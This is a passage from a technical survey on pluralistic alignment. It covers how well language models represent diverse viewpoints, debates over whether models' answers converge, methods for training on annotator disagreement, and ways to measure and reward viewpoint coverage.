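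An answer can also seem neutral because it leaves views out. A bland, centrist answer may represent few people even if it offends nobody. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with an earlier study's ratings of political slant for seven of the models. Models with better coverage tended to be rated as more slanted, but the correlation was only −0.41, which could easily be chance with seven models.

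Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them for the 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores. But they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which makes a high correlation much easier to get. Using the published predictions for all eight models lowers the rank correlation with the human scores to about 0.26 and moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first. Small errors can reorder the models because their human scores were close together, but developers still shouldn't rely on this judge to choose between similar models.

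What the user has said may also affect which viewpoints a model leaves out. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks comments from online discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Models covered fewer claims when the user had revealed a belief, so people who already have an opinion may be shown a narrower range of views.

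### Do different models write the same thing?

Asking a second assistant helps with a narrow answer only if the second answers differently. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that different models often give similar answers. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and generated 50 responses per model to a selection of them. When one model answered the same prompt 50 times, the average cosine similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

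To compare models, the researchers pooled the responses of 25 models to each prompt and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their responses fell into what the researchers describe as two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

In the same study, 25 people rated each of 750 responses. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed about a response or when the responses were of similar quality. A reward model may therefore score one response slightly higher than others that people like equally, and preference training can then magnify this difference.

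Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept most of the measurements but dispute what they mean. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with a baseline of about 0.11, the score for responses to unrelated prompts. Any two answers to the same question will score far higher than that, whether people or models wrote them, because they share a topic, a language and much of their vocabulary.

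Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. In the original study's data, these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. Much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt, but scores above 0.8 were still two to three times as common among same-prompt pairs overall as among pairs with different ideas.

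The overlap between models is also hard to interpret. The 50 most similar responses came from eight models. They could all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct style, and would have come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Nobody has measured what 25 independent writers would produce.

Models' metaphors for time were more concentrated than the original study implied when it described two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each response compared time to, and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. In 2,150 of the original study's responses, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. In 750 new responses from 15 models, the figures were 80.5% and 13.6%. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and the river is an ancient metaphor that many people would choose too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried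 to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most were machine-written.

### Are people's answers more varied?

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with human ones. The researchers took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public collection in which volunteers had written at least three answers to each prompt. They generated 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open models. The table combines their results with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the same embedding model but different prompts.

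| Pair of texts | Typical cosine similarity | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Models' answers to different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two people's answers to the same prompt | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Models' answers to the same prompt with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two models' answers to the same prompt | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| One model's answers to the same prompt | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

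In all 13 languages, answers from the same model were more alike than answers from different people. This comparison is relevant to the concern about widespread use, since many people may consult the same model, but it compares one source with several. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and it reduces the gap in similarity from 0.20 to 0.09. The models' answers were still more alike than the people's in 12 languages, but in Basque the people's answers were more alike.

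The result held in every language with two other embedding models, and with a measure that counts shared four-character strings. On that measure, answers from one model scored 0.28 and answers from different people scored 0.13. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but cutting every text to 500 characters hardly changed the gap.

The better a model translated into a language, the larger the gap was in that language. If this pattern holds, models could become more repetitive in smaller languages as they improve. But Davey and colleagues did not change any model's ability, so they can't say that better language skills cause the repetition. Basque was also the only low-resource language tested. Some very small models looked varied in Basque and Japanese only because their output was incoherent.

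These results answer part of Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, because a shared prompt can't explain why models' answers are more alike than those of people given the same prompt. A common style could explain it, since models tend to write long, orderly answers in a similar tone, whereas volunteers vary in how much they write and how carefully. Davey and colleagues did not sort the answers by idea, so the gap they found could come from wording, content or both. Neither *Artificial Hivemind* nor its multilingual extension measured how many people's opinions were missing.

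The distinction matters for judging Schaeffer and colleagues' own remedy. They tried five ways of rewording the request for a metaphor, one of which told the model to write as a poet known for unexpected imagery. This persona more than tripled the number of independent directions in which the embeddings varied, from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified, but the share that couldn't be classified roughly doubled.

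Prompting clearly makes responses more varied by some measures, which weakens Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that developers need to change how they train models. Whether prompting adds ideas is much less clear, and the test used metaphors instead of contested questions. A more varied set of arguments for car-free streets would still omit the views of residents who oppose them.

### Does using AI make people's writing more alike?

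Repetitive answers would matter more if people copied them into their own work. Moon, Green and Kushlev compared college admissions essays written by people with essays written by GPT-4. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), the human essays added about two to eight times as much variety to the collection as the GPT-4 essays. That is a large effect, but the study compared essays GPT-4 wrote itself, not essays students wrote with its help.

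Experiments have also found that people's stories and ideas become more alike when they use AI. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas generated by AI. Readers rated the resulting stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another. In a brainstorming study by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas, but their ideas overlapped more with those of other users.

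An assistant can improve each writer's work while making the group's work less varied. Suppose ten people would each have written a mediocre story with a different plot, and an assistant suggests the same better plot to all of them. Every story improves, but readers get one plot instead of ten. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles might expose writers to more ideas, but might also distract them.

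Argumentative writing bears more directly on viewpoints. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study in which Padmakumar and He had people write essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the study as showing that help from an instruction-tuned model made the content less varied. But essays can become less varied in their examples or phrasing while the writers still disagree.

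Recent experiments have improved on the early designs. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that, like Doshi and Hauser's, measures how close texts are to their group's average. It concludes that models can neither simulate nor sustain the creativity that comes from differences between people. The researchers preregistered several measures of variety and chose their main one afterwards, but they also report the others. They used human ratings of quality because models used as judges systematically favoured text written by models.

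In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants outlined their stories before some of them got access to AI. This let the researchers check whether the groups already differed in variety, although outlines are hard to compare directly with finished stories.

In most of this research, a person writes and the AI makes suggestions. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that AI increasingly does most of the writing, and that few experiments have varied the stage at which a person contributes. The measured effects may understate the effect on someone who only edits a finished AI draft, or overstate it for someone who asks for occasional suggestions.

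### Does it make their opinions more alike?

There is less evidence about opinions. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which writing with an opinionated language model affected users' own views. But views can change without becoming more alike. Suppose two residents rate car-free streets 2 and 8 out of 10. If an assistant raises both ratings by one point, they remain six points apart. If it instead moves each rating a tenth of the way towards 7, they become 2.5 and 7.9, or 5.4 points apart. An experiment has to measure the spread of opinion as well as the average to tell these cases apart.

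*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) proposes a way to study how opinions spread in groups of people and models. Participants in a network see their neighbours' statements and repeatedly select and revise them, and researchers can replace some of the people with models. In 42 runs with only models, the models converged more when told to look for the group's likely consensus than when asked for their own opinions. A second measure declined similarly under both instructions, with no significant difference by the end (an effect size of 0.15). Because these runs included no people, they can't show how far people would move towards the models' views.

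## Can models learn from disagreement among annotators?

Models can learn from disagreement, but so far they have learned the average level of disagreement better than which texts people disagree about. For example, two annotators, Dina and Omar, might call the comment "A woman's first duty is to her home" sexist, while a third, Huda, disagrees because she reads it as praise for family life. A majority vote labels the comment "sexist" and drops Huda's judgement. A developer who keeps every annotator's label can instead train a model on all of them, though the methods for doing this differ in how much of the disagreement they preserve.

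### Soft labels

A soft label gives each answer its share of the annotators' votes, so the comment's label becomes two-thirds sexist and one-third not sexist. If the model gives "sexist" a probability of p, its loss on the comment is

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\tfrac{2}{3}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln(1-p)$$

This is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, so it is lowest when p matches the share of votes, 2/3. The loss for the majority label is −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. A model that gives "sexist" a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01 under the majority label. Under the soft label its loss is 1.54, compared with 0.64 at p = 2/3.

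The two kinds of training differ less when panels are small. Suppose a dataset has many similar comments, each with its own random panel of three, and two-thirds of all annotators would call each comment sexist. The majority label is then "sexist" for 74% of the comments, so a model trained on majority labels learns a probability of about 74% instead of 67%. With panels of eleven, it would learn 88%.

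Like any share of votes, a soft label doesn't show who objected.

### Predicting each annotator's label

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, keep the identities by giving the model one output per annotator. A shared network reads the comment, and a separate output predicts each person's label. If the three outputs give "sexist" probabilities of p_D, p_O and p_H, the loss is

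$$L = -\ln p_D - \ln p_O - \ln(1-p_H)$$

The developer can still take the majority of the outputs when a single answer is needed, and can treat wide variation among them as a sign that people would disagree. Across seven binary classification tasks, this method performed as well as or better than training on merged labels. Its uncertainty estimates also tracked annotator disagreement more closely than traditional estimates did.

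In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) focus on the people a text is about. Their model predicts individual annotators' ratings and the group that a text targets, then combines the two to predict how members of that group would rate it. For the comment about a woman's duty, it would predict women's ratings, even if few of the annotators were women. The model improved on the baseline by 22% at predicting individual ratings and by 33% at predicting the variance among annotators. Demographic information helped, but people's answers to questions about their experiences online made most of it unnecessary. This fits with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographic information adds little when a model has better information about each annotator. Members of the targeted group may disagree with each other, as Dina and Huda do, so someone still has to decide how to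 combine their views.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose judgements count. Its system learned from 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. It predicts how any of the 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment, much as a streaming service predicts which films a viewer will like. The developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws 12 matching annotators at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this process many times and returns the median of the averages.

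Suppose the system predicts that 70% of women and 40% of men would call the comment about a woman's duty sexist. In a jury of six women and six men, an average of 55% of jurors would call it sexist. In a jury of three women and nine men, the figure would be 47.5%. The make-up of the jury can therefore affect whether a platform removes the comment.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that in the dataset's pool of annotators, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as large. These juries changed 14% of the classifications, the figure Munir and colleagues cite. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on merged labels.

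Jury learning requires developers to choose explicitly whose views to include, but it doesn't determine which choice is right. The jurors are also simulated, so the system has to predict how real people would judge a comment they never saw. Taking the median limits the effect of poor predictions about a few jurors, but it helps less if the system is wrong about most of them in the same way.

### Grouping annotators who label alike

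Modelling every annotator is difficult when some of them label very little. In GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, annotators contributed between 3 and 4,800 labels each. In *Beyond Majority Voting: Agreement-Based Clustering*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) therefore group annotators by how much they agree. They calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators on the items both have labelled, then use a standard clustering algorithm to group people with high agreement. Each cluster gets one label per item, and the model has one output per cluster. For a set of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, the algorithm sorted eleven annotators into clusters of three, three and five.

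Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, clustering gave better results than either majority labels or separate modelling of each annotator. But the method still uses a majority vote to settle disagreements within a cluster, so if Dina, Omar and Huda fall into the same one, Huda's objection is lost again. Belay and colleagues also scored every method against majority-voted gold labels, so their results show that clustering helps a model predict the majority label, but don't show that it represents minorities better.

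### How majority labels flatter a classifier

A model can match every gold label and still disagree with a large share of the annotators. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) propose a score that measures how many people would accept each of a classifier's decisions. They first correct for labelling errors, which they estimate from how often people contradict themselves when they label the same item twice. In one group of comments with similar levels of disagreement, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies an error rate of 17.6%. If six of ten annotators call a comment in this group toxic, the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 65%. A classifier that calls the comment toxic is scored as correct against the majority label, but about 35% of people would disagree with it.

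Gordon and colleagues applied the correction to an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's answer. The table shows how often individual annotators would agree with that classifier.

| Task | Agreement with labels as recorded | After removing slips |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the meaning of a word | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Naming the object in a photograph | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Rating adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 83.5% |
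| Judging whether an article is credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |

A score against gold labels is a reasonable guide for the first task in the table and a very poor one for the last. The gap was also large on a popular toxic-comment dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its usual measure is ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. A real model's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726 after the correction. Even the imaginary perfect classifier scored only 0.73, and it missed about half of the "toxic" judgements because so many came from annotators in the minority.

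The exact figures depend on how researchers estimate slips. When Gordon and colleagues estimated them from patterns across annotators instead of repeated labels, the perfect classifier scored 0.81. In a test on comments that people had labelled at least three times, the correction moved accuracy only 27% of the way towards its ideal value. The perfect classifier still scored far below 1 whichever estimate they used.

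Soft labels don't remove this limit. A platform has to either delete a comment or leave it up, so even if a model predicts a 65/35 split perfectly, the decision will go against at least 35% of people.

### A competition to predict disagreement

Researchers need different measures to tell whether a model has learned the disagreement among annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, whose measures are now used elsewhere. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. One task was to predict the share of annotators who chose each label, and the other was to predict what each annotator chose.

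For labels without an order, the competition scored the predicted shares by Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance. A model that gives the comment about a woman's duty a 90% chance of being sexist has a distance of |0.90 − 2/3| + |0.10 − 1/3| ≈ 0.47. For labels on a scale, the competition used the Wasserstein distance. The error on individual annotators is the share of labels predicted wrongly or, for scales, the average absolute error as a fraction of the scale's length. The baseline in the table always gives the most frequent answer in the training data.

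| Dataset | Annotators | Distance from votes, best system / baseline | Error on individuals, best system / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, scale of 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.75 / 1.17 | 0.16 / 0.24 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.42 / 0.52 | 0.29 / 0.32 |
| Paraphrase, scale of −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.98 / 3.23 | 0.08 / 0.36 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.23 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.35 |

The best systems clearly learned something about the votes in all four datasets. Predicting individual annotators' labels was much harder when there were many annotators. On the irony dataset, the best system got 29% of these labels wrong, compared with 32% for always giving the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. The large gains came on the two datasets in which the same four people labelled everything and explained their labels. The leading systems used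 those explanations, which can come close to stating the label, so their scores may not predict how well they would do on texts without explanations.

The three best teams overall each predicted individual annotators' labels, then combined them to estimate the share of annotators choosing each label. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these teams' systems, which put ten examples of an annotator's past labels into a language model's prompt and asked it to label new texts as that person would. The winning team used a similar method and found that past labels helped a great deal, while demographic details had a negligible effect. Another team's smaller model did benefit from information on annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

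Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore shows that models can learn the labeling habits of people in their training data, but a platform usually needs to know how people outside that data would react.

### What happens on disputed posts

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result for HateXplain, a dataset of posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. In 42.6% of the disagreements, annotators were divided between "hateful" and "offensive". A model trained on majority labels and one trained on soft labels both classified about 80% of the undisputed posts correctly, but only about 58% of the disputed ones. With a model that had one output per annotator, this gap in accuracy grew from 22 to 28 percentage points. Three other remedies failed to close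 it.

But accuracy against a majority label is not a fair test on disputed posts. Suppose there are two labels, and a share p of all possible annotators would choose the more common one. If a random panel of three splits two to one, the probability that its majority chose the more common label is

$$\frac{3p^2(1-p)}{3p^2(1-p)+3p(1-p)^2} = p$$

If p were 2/3, even a model that predicted the population's vote exactly could match the majority label on only two-thirds of such posts. HateXplain has three labels, so this limit doesn't apply exactly, but 58% may be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

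The test also doesn't measure what soft labels are meant to add, since a model that predicts "hateful" with 60% confidence gets the same score as one that predicts it with 99%. Muhumuza and colleagues' confidence figures are more informative. When the model trained on majority labels was wrong about a post near the boundary, its average confidence was 71%, compared with 50% for the model with separate outputs. Lower confidence is appropriate there because the annotators disagreed. However, the model with separate outputs got only 24.5% of the disputed "offensive" posts right, which is worse than guessing at random among the three labels.

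Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed earlier, in the design of the annotation. Better instructions won't resolve differences in values, but collecting more labels per post would help because researchers could then score models against a reliable estimate of how opinions are divided.

### Do soft labels find the disputed comments?

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), a study of sexism in Arabic, uses better measures. It covers 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect, and they disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. Slips probably explain less than a third of this disagreement. When annotators saw a comment again, they gave the same label 93.4% of the time, which implies a slip rate of about 3.4%. If all three annotators shared the same views, slips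 at that rate would split them on about 10% of comments. That estimate rests on 96 repeated comments, and people may be less consistent on borderline cases.

Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models in three ways. The table shows the two models' average scores on the combined test set. Macro-F1 measures agreement with the majority label, weighting both classes equally. Higher scores are better.

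| Training | Macro-F1 | Manhattan distance from votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.765 | 0.496 |
| Soft labels | 0.774 | 0.462 |
| One output per annotator | 0.774 | 0.447 |

Training on soft labels, which record how annotators' votes split, didn't make the models worse at predicting the majority label, and it brought their predictions somewhat closer to the split. But predictions improved for disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons and got worse for unanimous comments in six. A model can produce this pattern without recognising which comments are disputed. If it lowers its confidence from 95% to 80% on every comment, it moves closer to the votes on comments that two of three annotators call sexist and further from the votes on comments that all three call sexist.

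A direct test supports this explanation. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how often each model's prediction was less certain for a disputed comment than for a unanimous one. Guessing would score 50%. The Arabic models scored 58% to 67%, and a simple method based on word counts scored 59% to 60%. A moderator who relied on these models to pick comments for human review would miss many of the disputed ones.

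Scoring against majority labels also hid a large difference between types of model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, given the annotators' definition of sexism and a few examples, scored a Macro-F1 of 0.799 on the combined test set, close to the 0.771 of the better Arabic model trained on majority labels. But the Arabic models missed 31% to 56% of the comments that two of three annotators called sexist, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 51% to 59% of the comments that only one annotator called sexist. One researcher sorted 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly flagged and the Arabic models had not. Of these, 35 gave religious advice or advice about modesty, and all three annotators had judged 23 of the 35 not sexist. A platform that replaced one model with the other would see little change in the overall score but would remove different people's comments.

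### Can language models predict disagreement by themselves?

Most datasets have too few labels per item to train on disagreement. A language model that could predict how people's labels would divide might make up for the missing labels. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters could do this for hate speech, three kinds of emotion and preferences between chatbot responses.

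Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, whose training rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. On texts that strongly divided people, the reasoning models came closer to the actual split in only 18% of comparisons, and giving them longer to reason rarely helped. Asking the chat models to reason step by step helped in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself is probably not the problem. The researchers also read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model differed. The reasoning models' output mostly focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them alike, while the chat models' output dealt more with differences in people's backgrounds.

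How the model was asked also mattered, as it does in opinion surveys. On the divisive texts, asking for the percentage of people who would choose a label beat sampling ten answers in 98% of comparisons. Sampling was usually better for predicting the majority label, so a developer who chooses a method by its accuracy on gold labels may choose the one that is worse at finding disagreement.

Even the better methods did badly on the texts Ni and colleagues selected, where the minority's share was between a third and a half. A program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 17 percentage points on these texts, but the ordinary models with step-by-step reasoning were off by 19 to 28 points on average, depending on the dataset and prompt. In four of the five datasets, small models trained on thousands of human labels were better than the best language model at predicting which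 texts divide people. The exception was chatbot preferences, the judgements that preference training depends on. There, the small models' predictions had almost no correlation with the real disagreement (0.02 at best), and the best language model's correlation was only 0.23.

Language models also replace human annotators, which raises the question of whose labels theirs resemble. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had three models label texts for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models' probability of agreeing with an annotator ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55 across groups defined by gender, race and education. The direction of the differences also varied. For example, models agreed more with White annotators on offensiveness but less on one of the toxicity datasets. The level of disagreement among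 annotators predicted whether a model agreed with any one of them far better than demographics did.

Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who label data with language models needn't worry much about under-representing particular groups. This conclusion is reasonable for the broad groups they tested, such as White and non-White. They did not test groups defined by belief, although in Sap and colleagues' study beliefs predicted ratings much better than race did. A model can also represent every demographic group equally well and still leave out the minority opinion within each. If it gives one label to a text that divides each group two to one, that label differs from the judgment of at least a third of the people in every group.

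Majority labels may also make poor examples in a prompt. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, gave language models 45 examples of texts labelled for emotions or moral themes, with labels from either one annotator or the merged votes. The models then predicted the same source's labels for new texts. They were usually worse at predicting the merged labels than most individuals' labels. A likely reason is that different annotators are in the majority on different texts, so the merged labels may follow no consistent rule. Annotators who disagreed more with the majority also tended to be easier to predict.

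The evidence is correlational and comes from only 11 annotators. Merged labels also can't fully explain the language models' difficulties, since a small model trained in the usual way predicted those same labels better than any of the language models did. But the result agrees with the competition's, where examples of one person's past labels were the most useful information a prompt could contain. Developers can write such prompts only if they have kept each annotator's labels separate.

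## How can a model represent several viewpoints?

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can represent several viewpoints: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. A developer first has to decide which of these to aim for. Each needs its own test, because a model can achieve any one and fail at the other two.

### Three aims for one question

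The first aim, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. A model with Overton pluralism includes all the reasonable answers in its response. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Asked whether the city should expand its car-free streets, such a model would explain the cases for expanding them, for expanding them with exemptions, and for leaving them as they are.

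A steerable model changes its answer to suit the request. If a user asks it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it should do so throughout its answer and would probably recommend exemptions. A distributional model gives the three answers in the same proportions as the residents do.

Each model in the table achieves only one of these aims.

| Model's behaviour | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
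|---|---|---|---|
| Describes all three positions, even when asked to argue for one | Yes | No | No |
| Argues for any position on request, but otherwise always says yes | No | Yes | No |
| Picks one position in the residents' proportions, whatever the request | No | No | Yes |

The aims suit different users. A resident who hasn't made up her mind needs the first model, and one who wants help with a letter to the council needs the second. The third would help a researcher test survey questions before putting them to real people.

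A distributional model is poorly suited to giving advice because each user sees only one sample from the distribution at a time. A resident who asked it in three separate conversations would have a 15% chance (6 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.15) of hearing all three positions. After ten, the chance would still be only 78%. Sorensen and colleagues add that such a model expresses a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless the developer first limits it to reasonable answers.

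Post-training may make a model's answers more alike while letting each answer cover more views than the base model's did. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake et al., 2024) attributes much of the apparent loss of variety in assistants to quality control and to longer answers, which combine information from several of the base model's answers. But models still covered an average of only 39% of viewpoints in the Overton benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues.

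### Whose views should the model match?

A model can match a population's opinions exactly and still be wrong about every group in it, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that swaps the opinions of two equally large groups. The errors cancel because overall support for an answer y is an average over groups, weighted by each group's share of the population, w_g:

$$P(y)=\sum_g w_g\,P(y\mid g)$$

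If 80% of one group and 20% of another support a policy, the average is 50%, and it stays 50% if a model swaps the two figures. A model could therefore match the average support for removing cars from a city centre while wrongly assigning the 80% to people who drive in to work and the 20% to people who live there.

A claim that a model "reflects public opinion" can't be tested unless it specifies which public. Residents, commuters and shopkeepers may be split differently on car-free streets, and if they are, the same answers can't match all three groups. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism and related topics, and only 29 specified both an aim and a real population clearly enough to fit their classification. Only four of those 29 dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of the four examined the range of views within a particular country or demographic group.

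Naming smaller groups makes a claim more precise but harder to check. A survey of 1,000 residents can estimate how a city's opinion is divided to within about three percentage points, but if only 40 of them are wheelchair users, the estimate for that group could be off by 15 points. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing models on questions where groups agree, because a model that invents differences there is reproducing stereotypes.

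### Rewarding a model for covering more views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to cover more views without being asked to. They started with a dataset of social situations, each paired with perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and ensured each situation had at least five perspectives. They then trained a text-similarity model to recognise when two sentences express the same perspective.

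Next, they fine-tuned the models on example answers that list perspectives and then summarise them. The final stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model wrote several answers to the same question, a program scored each one, and training made those that scored above average more likely.

The score has three parts. An answer gets up to 1.5 points for coverage, the share of the reference perspectives that it includes. It gets up to 0.3 for uniqueness, the share of its own perspectives that are distinct from one another, and up to 0.2 for a tidy format.

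Suppose the reference list for car-free streets contains the three positions. An answer gives four perspectives: two nearly identical arguments for expansion, one for exemptions, and one for making buses free instead. The answer covers two of the three reference positions, and three of its four perspectives are distinct. The program pairs each perspective with at most one reference, so repeating an argument can't raise coverage.

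The table compares the largest model they trained with models explicitly instructed to give several perspectives. The first score is the average probability, as judged by another language model, that an answer expresses a reference perspective. The second comes from a version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of human raters.

| Model | Match with reference perspectives | Overton benchmark |
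|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, instructed | 27.3% | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 47.2% | 0.428 |
| gpt-oss 20B, instructed | 34.0% | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 39.2% | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped, since the same 8-billion-parameter model improved on both tests. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is less convincing because it appears only on the test whose reference perspectives come from the same dataset as the training data. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the outside benchmark. Automatic judges also make mistakes about viewpoints. Nie and colleagues found that models misclassify arguments that concede a point, such as "Some shops would lose trade, but cleaner air is worth it".

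The uniqueness reward mainly prevented padding. Without it, a 3-billion-parameter model covered about as many perspectives, but its answers kept getting longer during training and were more repetitive. When uniqueness was given the same weight as coverage, the match on questions with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6% to 43.7%.

None of the rewards discourages the model from inventing views. Wu and Bodhwani recommend two measures for this reason. If H is the set of views that people support and M is the set that the answer presents, then

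$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{validity}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}$$

In the example, coverage is 2/3. Validity is also 2/3, because two of the three distinct views in the answer are on the list. Adding five more proposals that nobody supports would leave coverage unchanged and lower validity to 2/8. Fu and colleagues' reward would not fall, because each invented proposal counts as distinct.

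### Who decides which views are reasonable?

Both measures depend on a list of supported views, which someone has to draw up. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and keeping those that enough people consider reasonable. The threshold then determines which views are included. In the city example, a threshold of 10% support keeps all three positions, while 20% removes the opponents' view.

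Fu and colleagues left most of this decision to a language model, which wrote the original perspectives. People reviewed them, but training can't reward a view that the first model didn't generate, so the model being trained may learn to omit it too. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoid this problem by asking participants for their own views, but this costs much more.

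A list that includes too many views causes the opposite problem, false balance, in which a model treats a poorly supported view as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but note that models do this poorly.

### Consulting several models

An older approach gets different views from different models. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, trained six copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each of these "community models" comments on the user's question, and a main model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

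- For Overton pluralism, it summarises all six comments in one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the perspective the user asked for and bases its answer on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it reads one comment at a time and estimates the probability of each possible answer. The system then averages the six sets of probabilities, giving each community a weight that matches its share of the population.

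Across six main models, the system's answers covered 68.5% more of the values listed for each situation. The gains from steering were smaller. With ChatGPT as the main model, the system predicted a demographic group's most common survey answer 56.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for ChatGPT alone. With Llama 2 13B, the figures were 50.8% and 44.8%.

Newer models have largely caught up with this system. Fu and colleagues tested a version built around Qwen3-14B, and it matched 39.2% of the reference perspectives, the same as GPT-5.4 on its own. On the Overton benchmark, it scored 0.389, lower than GPT-5.4's score. The design's remaining practical advantage is that a developer who finds that a community is missing can add a model for it without retraining the main one.

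Averaging the communities' answers works only if the weights are right. Suppose the system says yes to car-free streets 80% of the time with one community model and 20% of the time with another, trained on a drivers' forum. With equal weights, the average is 50%. If the developer adds a model trained on a second forum used by the same drivers, the average falls to 40%, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Weights based on population shares would prevent this, but only if the communities don't overlap and the developer knows how large each one is. Weighting also can't represent a community that has no model, such as people who rarely write online.

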